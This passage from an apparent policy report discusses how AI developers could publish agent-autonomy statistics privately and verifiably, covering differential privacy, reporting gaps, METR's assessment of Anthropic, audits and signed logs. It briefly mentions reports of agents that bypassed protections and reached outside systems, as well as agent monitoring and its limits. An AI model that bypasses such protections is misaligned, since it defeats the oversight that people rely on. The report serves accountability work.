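Autonomy statistics are less exposed to this attack because a table of counts contains no free text that could reveal details such as someone's illness. But an attacker can use planted accounts to get around a minimum group size for counts too. If a company publishes figures only for groups of at least 50 customers, an attacker could open 49 accounts and have an agent on each one use an obscure medical billing tool. If a figure for that tool then appeared, the attacker would know that at least one other customer was using it.

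A minimum also does not protect a customer that dominates its group, such as the insurer. A second rule could cap each customer's share of a figure, as the old American policy on health care data did at 25%.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to each figure so that the published figure reveals little about whether any one customer contributed. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues set out the approach in a 2006 paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

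A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one customer can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. At that setting, if an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a hospital is in the data, the published figure can raise that to at most 73%. This limit holds no matter how many accounts the observer has planted.

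The simplest way to provide this guarantee for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which draws the noise from a distribution centred on zero. The scale of the noise is

scale = (largest contribution of one customer) / ε

and its standard deviation is the scale multiplied by the square root of 2. The table gives the results for ε = 1.

| Largest contribution of one customer | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains the noise 95% of the time |
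|---|---|---|
| 1 action | About 1.4 | ±3 |
| 10,000 actions | About 14,000 | ±30,000 |
| 58 million actions | About 82 million | ±174 million |

Suppose the developer has 400,000 customers, whose agents made 2 billion tool calls in the quarter, and the developer counts at most 10,000 calls from each customer. Noise of 14,000 calls would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the total. In a category with only 20,000 calls, such as irreversible payments, the same noise would be 70% of the true figure.

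The cap itself distorts the insurance figure more, because the insurer's 58 million calls would count as 10,000 and most of the category would disappear. Raising the cap to 58 million would keep every call, but the noise would then be larger than the whole insurance category, though still only about 4% of the company's 2 billion calls. Differential privacy therefore suits company-wide totals much better than breakdowns that one customer dominates.

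The company could protect each person instead of each business. One employee's agents make far fewer calls than the whole insurer's, so the cap and the noise could be much smaller. The insurer's total would then be visible, which is more a matter of commercial confidentiality than of personal privacy.

Percentiles also need a cap on each customer's contribution. A company could use at most 20 randomly chosen turns from each customer, so that one customer's overnight jobs couldn't determine the result. But the percentile would then describe a mixture of customers rather than all the turns agents ran, and it might be much lower.

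Repeated reports weaken the differential privacy guarantee because an observer can combine them. If a customer appears in four quarterly figures, each published at ε = 1, the total is ε = 4, and an observer's 50% suspicion about that customer could rise to 98%. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would mean using ε = 0.25 each quarter, with four times as much noise. Extra breakdowns weaken the guarantee in the same way if one customer can appear in several of them.

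Anthropic's researchers considered formal privacy guarantees difficult for Clio because it produces detailed text. *Urania* (2025) shows that such guarantees are possible even for this kind of output, with a system that summarises chatbot use under end-to-end differential privacy. They are easier to provide for counts of turns and tool calls.

### Rare uses that disappear

Privacy rules that hide small groups may also hide the most dangerous uses of agents. The minimums in Anthropic's February study, for example, excluded any task that only a few customers performed. One of the riskier groups it reported involved moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. If only three laboratories had been doing this, the study would have left it out.

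Anthropic avoids this blind spot in its own safety work. According to Tamkin and colleagues, when the company uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and can link the results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff can see those results. A regulator could similarly publish statistics on the larger groups and receive those on the small ones confidentially.

A company could still publish some information about rare uses. It could combine a dozen small groups into one category of high-risk laboratory work instead of dropping them. It could also count customers rather than actions. Each customer would then add at most 1 to the count, so at ε = 1 the published number would usually be within 3 of the true one. Readers could distinguish 30 customers from 10, but they couldn't tell whether there were two or none. A regulator would need an incident report to learn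 about a single case of extreme misuse, for which Clio isn't useful either.

### Keeping less of the log

Companies can count agents' actions without keeping a record of what the agents did. Each time a tool call ends, software can add one to a running total and discard the details. To report run length, a company only needs to tally how many turns lasted one minute, two minutes and so on. It can then work out the 99.9th percentile to the nearest minute without storing any prompts. But without the details, the company couldn't calculate new statistics about past activity, and an auditor would have less to examine.

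Activity logs can also contain information about people who have never used an agent. If an agent sorts a doctor's inbox, its log may include patients' names and symptoms.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that organisations must process only the personal information they need for a specified purpose. But they must also be able to trace how agents use that information. The ICO doubts that organisations can effectively monitor a growing number of agents. The report's summary lists connections to unneeded databases and a lack of measures to monitor or stop activity as signs of a poorly implemented system.

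In October the ICO asked companies for evidence on 30 points. These include tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity with its actions, and audit trails that show whose data it used (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the call for evidence isn't binding.

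Such logs would help with investigations, but most autonomy statistics can be compiled without them. A reporting law could require tallies while explicitly not requiring companies to keep prompts or outputs. Otherwise, cautious companies might keep everything in case a regulator asked for it.

### Contracts that limit analysis

Many business customers have negotiated limits on what a developer can keep or study. Chan and colleagues describe services that don't log inputs or outputs, let customers have logs deleted after a set time, or keep data in the customer's own cloud. One "no-logging" service still kept logs for 72 hours. A contract that forbids retention would still allow the developer to update a tally as each call happened, but one that forbids analysis might not.

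Anthropic has varied which customers' data it includes in its studies. The 2024 Clio results excluded business and API customers, but its February 2026 study examined tool calls from the public API. *Enabling independent research* describes a stricter pilot this year, in which outside researchers designed their own studies of Claude. According to its appendix, the pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's study used roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and staff checked every group before releasing it.

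Those limits are reasonable for research that uses the content of conversations. Applied to simple counts, they would exclude many of the businesses whose agents matter most to regulators, with little benefit to privacy. A law could override contracts for a short list of counts and leave them in force for everything else. Under the Warner–Budd bill, companies could instead submit only what their contracts allow.

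### Government access to logs

As people hand more of their errands to agents, records of agent activity reveal more about what those people do. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, since their activity passes through a few companies. A government that wanted to know who had used an agent to look for an abortion clinic or contact a journalist could ask those companies instead of following people.

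Aggregate reports don't require this kind of access, but checking them might. Investigators also have legitimate reasons to ask for details. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes how the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. An enquiry into particular events is much less intrusive than a permanent right to search everyone's logs.

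Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party the least detail it needs, and requiring a compelling reason or a third party's approval before releasing records that identify a user. They also raise the possibility of data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may see the data.

A reporting scheme could also increase the power of large AI companies. If banks and shops accepted only agents from companies certified to report, people would have to use those companies, which would then hold even more of their users' records. Exempting small deployers and personal projects would reduce this pressure but leave gaps in the data.

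### Calculating figures where the logs are

Deployers could run an agreed program on their own logs and submit only the results, as in the early design for ASIAS. The developer wouldn't need to see the deployers' activity, contracts with the developer would be less of an obstacle, and there would be no new central store of logs for a government to search or a hacker to steal.

If deployers don't trust whoever collects the totals, each must add noise to its own count before submitting it. Suppose 10,000 deployers each report up to 10,000 calls at ε = 1. Their errors partly cancel out, but the combined noise still has a standard deviation of about 1.4 million calls. That is about 2% of a total of 60 million calls, but 70% of a category with 2 million. A trusted collector could add noise once, with a standard deviation of only 14,000. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum can be nearly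 as accurate without a trusted collector, but they are harder to run.

Small deployers may also lack the staff to install the program or notice when it breaks. This approach would work best for large businesses that already keep their own logs. Developers could continue to count activity in their own consumer products.

### Which statistics are safe to publish

| Statistic | Risk to users | Best treatment |
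|---|---|---|
| Company-wide turns, agent-hours and tool calls | Low, unless one customer dominates | Publish with a little noise |
| Company-wide shares of requests approved, refused or blocked | Low, unless one customer dominates | Publish |
| Company-wide 99.9th percentile run length | Uncertain, because a few customers may determine it | Publish if it passes the test below |
| Breakdowns by industry and type of action | Uncertain, and higher for narrow categories | Publish broad categories that pass the test |
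| Number of customers with a rare high-risk use | Low with noise | Publish the number; give details to a regulator |
| Figures for one customer, or records of individual sessions | High, even without names | Don't publish |

A company could test each uncertain figure by recalculating it without the largest customer's data. If the 99.9th percentile falls from 45 minutes to 20, it mostly describes that customer, whereas a fall to 44 means it describes many customers. A regulator could see the results without learning the customer's name.

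Narrow categories also need a test against deliberate attacks. A regulator could recruit 200 customers, half of whom had used agents for the work in question, and hire a team to guess which ones had. The team would have the draft table and public information, and could plant accounts beforehand. Guessing correctly about 50% of the time would be no better than chance and would support publication, while 80% would mean the table needs broader categories or more noise. If the noise needed to defeat the team would prevent officials from telling 20 risky customers from 60, the company should file that breakdown confidentially.

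## How much agent activity the reports would miss

Privacy rules deliberately remove some agent activity from published figures. A reporting law would miss much more by accident, either because the reporting companies couldn't see the activity or because the law didn't cover the company that could. Missing activity distorts the figures most when unreported agents work differently from reported ones.

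Suppose the companies that report account for 70% of all agent turns, and people interrupt 10% of those turns but only 2% of the other 30%. The published rate is 10%, but the true rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%. Suppose also that agent use doubles the next year, and most of the growth happens at companies that don't report.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at reporting companies | 70 million | 100 million |
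| Turns elsewhere | 30 million | 100 million |
| Interrupted turns at reporting companies | 7 million | 10 million |
| Interrupted turns elsewhere | 0.6 million | 2 million |
| Published intervention rate | 10% | 10% |
| True intervention rate | 7.6% | 6% |

The reports would show agent use growing by 43% and supervision holding steady. An auditor would find every published number correct, even though the true rate of supervision had fallen by about a fifth.

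The published rate could also be too low if most unreported use needs more correction than reported use does. A hobbyist with a weak model on a home computer, for example, may have to correct it constantly.

### What developers can't see

A reporting duty on model developers is the simplest to write, because there are few of them. But their reports would have the same gaps as Anthropic's API data, which can't show whole sessions or what happens after the model replies. For example, Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude ordered went through.

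Human review is the most serious omission. Suppose a law firm's agent drafts 500 contracts overnight and a lawyer reads each one in the morning. The developer's data would show all 500 as done without human involvement. Anthropic's classifier tends to err in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Even for Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, the data leave out runs that other software starts with nobody at the keyboard. The February study of run length and Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions both cover only interactive use. The omitted runs are probably among the least supervised.

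### Records split between companies

Most agents combine one company's model with another's scaffold. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best survey of these products, documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers used public information and wrote to the developers, but received substantive comments on only four entries.

Only four of the 30 agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make all four. Nearly all 30 agents rely on models from these three companies, although some Chinese developers use their own. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says this dependence creates opportunities for monitoring and a risk that one fault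 will spread to many agents.

Three companies' reports could therefore cover at least some activity from most of the agents in the index. This would help with counts of tool calls, but much less with run length or interventions, which depend on what happens in the scaffold. Nine of the agents let users choose between model providers. If an agent sent 70 of a session's requests to one developer and 50 to another, neither developer would have data on the whole session.

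Information about an agent's activity can be split among several companies. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for sales and customer service, runs only on OpenAI's models. If a customer sets up a Breeze agent to update a sales record whenever an email arrives, OpenAI receives the model requests, HubSpot's software runs the workflow, and only the customer knows whether staff check the records later. Breeze asks for approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms whose agents often run with no human involvement once deployed, so a 2% intervention rate is plausible for activity outside the reports.

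Customers may also lack the numbers, because twelve of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. Outsiders cannot get the missing numbers by watching web traffic either, since six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and only seven publish stable details that a website could use to recognise them.

The index is also incomplete, because it excludes agents that companies use only internally and those built for a single field, such as legal analysis. Staufer and colleagues mention a directory of more than 600 agents, so the 30 in the index are a small part of the market by number, though probably a much larger one by use.

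### Models on private machines

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no record of what the model does, so it has nothing to report.

Nobody knows how much agent activity depends on open-weight models. The largest published dataset comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by late 2025.

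Use has grown since then. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as in a similar week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six Chinese models accounted for 53% of those tokens. The ranking groups models by country, not by whether their weights are open, so it can't be used to update the one-third figure directly, but many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

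Token counts are a poor guide to agent work. More than half of the open-weight tokens in the 2025 study were used for roleplay, such as interactive stories, and only 15% to 20% for programming. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models take the largest share of spending on most kinds of task on OpenRouter. Open-weight models may therefore do less of the platform's agent work than their share of tokens suggests.

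OpenRouter's data also omit most of the market. Counting requests sent directly to developers would raise the share of closed models, while counting models that businesses run on their own machines would raise the share of open ones. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people are especially likely to run small models themselves, so small models could be losing share on OpenRouter while their total use grows. The one-third figure covers only open-weight use that goes through an intermediary, and the use that doesn't could be much larger or much smaller.

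Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the models that researchers said they had used. In 2026, 44% of papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Scientists may care more than businesses about being able to inspect a model, and many of these papers probably didn't involve agents. But the method shows that outsiders can measure some open-weight use without any company's cooperation.

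### American companies and Chinese models

After investigating three businesses, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported in November 2026 that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that "much of that use is hard to track". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that a company can download a model without any commercial relationship with its developer. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.

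Downloads don't measure use, since one copy can serve millions of customers or sit unused. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and an assistant built on one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use the technology, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

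The public may also not know which model a product is built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

The committees' Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, and they chose the three companies as illustrations, so their report is better evidence of how use goes unnoticed than of how common it is. The report also shows that regulators can sometimes get information about this activity. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere are large, easily identified companies, and all three gave the committees documents and briefings. Airbnb can keep a record of what its assistant does even if Alibaba has none.

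### Size thresholds

Laws usually exempt smaller companies to spare them paperwork. A reporting law could do the same and still cover most agent activity. If 30 of 600 agent products made 90% of all tool calls, the law could exempt the other 570 and miss only 10% of the calls. Many small companies' agents would also be counted in the totals of the developers that supply their models.

The bigger problem is that a threshold based on training compute and revenue, like the one in California's SB 53, doesn't measure how much agents do. A reporting duty with that threshold would probably miss Airbnb's assistant, however heavily people used it, because Airbnb adapts models that someone else trained. It would also miss a 20-person start-up whose agents made a billion payments.

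A threshold based on agent activity, such as 10 million tool calls a quarter, would fit better. Companies would have to count their calls to know whether the law applied to them, but a rough count would be enough unless they were near the threshold. The law should add up activity across a corporate group, so that a company couldn't stay under the threshold by dividing its agents among subsidiaries.

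### Who should have to report

Each possible remedy covers a different part of the market.

| Remedy | What it would add | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on model developers | Tool calls from most leading products | Whole sessions, later human review, downloaded models |
| Duty on scaffold makers | Run length, interruptions and approvals in products they host | Software that customers run or build themselves |
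| Duty on deployers | Use of any model, including downloaded ones, and later human review | Individuals, exempt businesses and agents that staff use without permission |
| Duty on cloud hosts | Volume of open-weight use on hosted services | Most approvals, and models on private hardware |
| Common logging standard | Sessions joined across companies | Anyone who doesn't adopt it |
| Sample surveys | An estimate of activity outside the reports | Rare uses and use that people hide or don't know about |

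Scaffold makers should have the main duty to report for products they host, because they can usually see when a run starts and stops and whether anyone approved an action. There are also fewer of them than deployers. The duty works less well for software that customers install. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have an open-source framework, and a user could delete the code that does the counting.

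For those products, a maker could report what its software permits. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code without running the agent. Such a score could show that a tool lets users turn off approvals, but not how many users do.

Large deployers that run a downloaded model or build their own scaffold should report, because no other company has the full record. This would cover cases like Airbnb's. A deployer might not know about every agent its staff use, but the inventories in the Stop Rogue AI Act would help with that.

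Cloud hosts could report some of the agent activity that other reports miss. OpenRouter can tell from metadata, without reading prompts, which requests end in a tool call, so other hosts that serve models could report similar totals. They would rarely know whether a person approved the call. A host that only rents out processors knows even less. It can see that a customer used 1,000 processors for a week, but not whether the customer was running agents, training a model or forecasting the weather.

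A logging standard would make all of these duties work better. Anthropic wants the industry to develop ways of linking requests into sessions while protecting privacy. For example, the scaffold could attach the same random number to every request in a session. The developer could then recognise 120 requests as one session, and two developers could combine their counts. Using a new number for each session would make it harder to follow one user over time. Developers would still miss agents that run entirely on private machines, because those agents would send them no requests.

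Existing surveys are too vague to show how much agent activity the reports would miss. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure includes both companies running a single trial and companies with thousands of agents. A more useful survey would have a random sample of businesses run a counting program on their logs for one week. It should oversample large businesses, because a few heavy users could account for most of the activity. The government surveys that Congress is considering could help recruit the sample.

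*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, as a remedy, the House committees want an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product, and a standard for tracing where models come from. Both would help a regulator work out which products its existing reports fail to cover, though neither would count what agents do.

### When partial coverage is useful

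Reports that cover only some companies are still good evidence about those companies. If one developer's incident rate triples, a regulator can investigate without data from companies that don't report. The reports are much weaker evidence for claims about the whole economy, such as the claim that people supervise agents as closely as they did last year.

Even a rough survey would help with those claims. In the first year of the invented example, suppose a survey estimates that 20% to 40% of turns happen outside the reports and that people interrupt 1% to 4% of those turns. The true intervention rate would then be between 6.4% and 8.8%, so readers would know that the published 10% was too high. If they knew only that the reports covered 70% of turns, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

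The survey would need to be frequent, because companies can change models quickly. DoorDash told the committees that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model but could move most other uses almost immediately. A regulator could run the survey every quarter and print the estimated coverage beside each industry-wide figure. If coverage fell below half, the regulator should stop publishing the industry-wide rate and extend the reporting duty to whichever companies had gained the most activity.

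## Whether outsiders can check the reported figures

Outsiders need different evidence to detect a mistake, a slanted definition and a lie, even when all three produce the same figure. Suppose a company reports that people approved 60% of its agents' tool calls, when people had looked at only 40% of the calls before they ran. The company may have made an honest error, perhaps because software misclassified some of the calls. It may have picked a flattering definition, such as counting every call that a standing rule allowed as approved by the person who set the rule. Or it may have falsified its records.

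### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

Unintentional errors are the easiest to fix, as long as someone measures them. Anthropic used Claude to classify API calls and found that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but the company acknowledges that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The size of the error in the 73% figure depends on how often that happened.

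Two rates describe the classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of calls with human involvement that it labels correctly, and specificity is the share of calls without human involvement that it labels correctly. Anyone who knows both can correct the published figure:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

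Suppose Claude correctly marked every call that involved a person (a sensitivity of 1) but wrongly marked 30% of the others (a specificity of 0.7). The true share would be (0.73 − 0.30) / 0.7, or about 61%. Out of 1,000 calls, 614 would involve a person, and Claude would wrongly mark 116 of the other 386, which brings the observed total to 730.

The 30% is hypothetical, and it is optimistic to assume that Claude catches every call that involved a person. If Claude also missed 10% of those calls, the corrected figure would be about 72%, because the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out.

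Classification errors also distort comparisons. Anthropic found that human involvement was 20 percentage points higher on the simplest tasks than on highly complex ones. If Claude wrongly marked 30% of the calls without a person as having one in both groups, the real gap would be about 29 points. If a better classifier cut that error rate to 10%, the published share of calls with human involvement would drop from 73% to 65%, even though people were supervising agents as closely as before.

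A company can estimate the error rates by having people check a sample. If reviewers checked 200 calls that had no human involvement and found that Claude had labelled 60 of them as having it, the false-positive rate would be 30%, give or take 6 points, and the corrected share of calls with human involvement would be between 58% and 64%. Anthropic couldn't inspect its customers' records by hand for privacy reasons, so it validated Claude's labels against internal data where possible. Anthropic's own staff may supervise agents differently from its customers, so an auditor would learn more from a few hundred calls that customers had agreed to share.

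### Accurate figures that mislead

An accurate figure can still mislead. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant guessed that engineers' productivity might not even double if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Another asked whether that could be true if the 90% covered only code committed to the relevant repositories.

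The choice of what to count can greatly change the reported share. Suppose a company's engineers add 800,000 lines to its products in a month, and AI wrote 600,000 of them. The AI share is 75%. If the company also counts 1.2 million lines of throwaway scripts, all written by AI, the share is 90%. An auditor who only checked the arithmetic would confirm either figure. To catch the problem, the auditor has to ask which code the company counted and whether it changed that rule since the last report.

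### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check on an AI company so far examined the speed of its research rather than the autonomy of its agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

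*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when models became available to most employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

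METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but much less certain about the 80% estimate. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Access also let METR assess a much less reliable figure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere. If Anthropic had published the poll result as its rate of acceleration, the figure would have been six times METR's estimate.

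METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," as Brinsa reports. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

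The public report gave the figure as "less than two", which was true, but METR calculated it as 1.97 and suggested that "about two" would have been more informative. METR needed the private version of the report for this calculation, so readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to two the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

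In May, METR (2026) also found that the previous edition, Anthropic's February risk report, didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and how little detail they asked for, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Better survey design could fix most of these problems, and they don't imply that the company meant to mislead.

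### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, but METR was entitled to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind them. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research.

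Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Protecting research secrets is a serious reason to redact, especially for a company whose chief executive has called on the whole industry to slow down. An estimate of how much progress came from better algorithms could show a rival where to invest. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and readers can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a research secret or hides an embarrassing result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both readers of that story and experts who read the full assessment had to take METR's word for that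 figure.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic removed this from the project midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders still have no independent confirmation of the breakdown that Anthropic published in September.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Examiners with legal powers, such as those in ARI's plan, could also read it without publishing it.

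### METR's independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

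The November assessment, published seven weeks later, gives some support to both sides. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But it criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in one year, which is evidence against the idea that it is too friendly to find fault.

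Gyges's point about authority is stronger. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR couldn't insist on it. Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic has volunteered for the arrangement and could end it.

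### Checking published figures against each other

Outsiders can do some checking without access to a company's internal data by combining figures it has published separately. Pistillo and colleagues estimated Anthropic's weekly total of transcripts this way. They divided the number that software flags each week, about 100,000, by the flag rate, which Anthropic puts at roughly one or two in every thousand. The total is 50 million transcripts at two in a thousand (100,000 / 0.002) and 100 million at one in a thousand. The 50 or so transcripts that staff review each week are therefore between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total.

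The calculation assumes that the flags, the flag rate and the reviews all describe the same transcripts over the same period. Anthropic also rounded all three figures, and they cover only its most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues therefore make a more cautious claim in their main text, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. Fifty reviews would exceed that share only if the true weekly total were below 500,000 transcripts, a hundredth of their lower estimate.

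Readers can roughly check the estimate against other published figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. To produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each agent would have to complete one every three to six minutes, day and night. The company also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or at least two to five per transcript. These figures are consistent if most transcripts are short. If Anthropic had also reported that a typical transcript lasted two hours, 30,000 agents could have produced only about 2.5 million a week, and readers would know that some of the figures were wrong or covered different activity.

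This kind of arithmetic takes little effort, and it works best for catching careless reporting. A company that wanted to deceive people could invent numbers that agree with each other.

### Independent audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

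An audit today could catch many honest errors and misleading definitions, but a clean result wouldn't rule out falsification. Definitions need particular attention, since yearly audits under the Digital Services Act haven't stopped platforms from filing conflicting totals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so each finding should expire when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

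Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow. But they also propose controls on auditors. Policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company.

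Deleted sessions won't appear in any sample of the company's logs, so an auditor has to look for them using records from outside the company. Suppose a company has deleted 2% of its customers' sessions. If the auditor picks 300 sessions at random from the customers' own records and looks for each in the company's logs, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will be missing. Internal agents have no customers, so the auditor would need another source, such as bills for rented computing power.

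### Securities filings

Legal liability gives a company a reason to check its figures before anyone else does. Infobae reported in October that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over a false or misleading claim in a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, if the claim is important to investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law also covers omissions that make a statement misleading, so it can apply to selective definitions as well as false numbers.

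But few investors would care about the 99.9th percentile of run length, and someone would still have to discover that a figure was wrong. Liability could also make companies publish less, since the safest legal advice about an optional statistic is to leave it out. Investors would also find it much harder to disprove a judgment than a count, such as lines of code. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, for example, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

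### Signed logs

A signed log makes it hard to change old records without anyone noticing. For each new entry, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Once a day, the company digitally signs the latest hash and sends it to a regulator, who can't use it to read the log. But if the company changed 50 of June's refusals to approvals in December, an auditor who recalculated June's hashes would find that they no longer matched the ones the regulator had received.

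Signing does not ensure that the original entries are true. A company could record standing settings as human approvals from the start, or leave some sessions out of the log, and every hash would still match. Customers could expose missing sessions by signing their own record of each one. Companies would also have to keep the logs, because a hash is useless to an auditor without the original entries.

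### Whistleblowers and outside data

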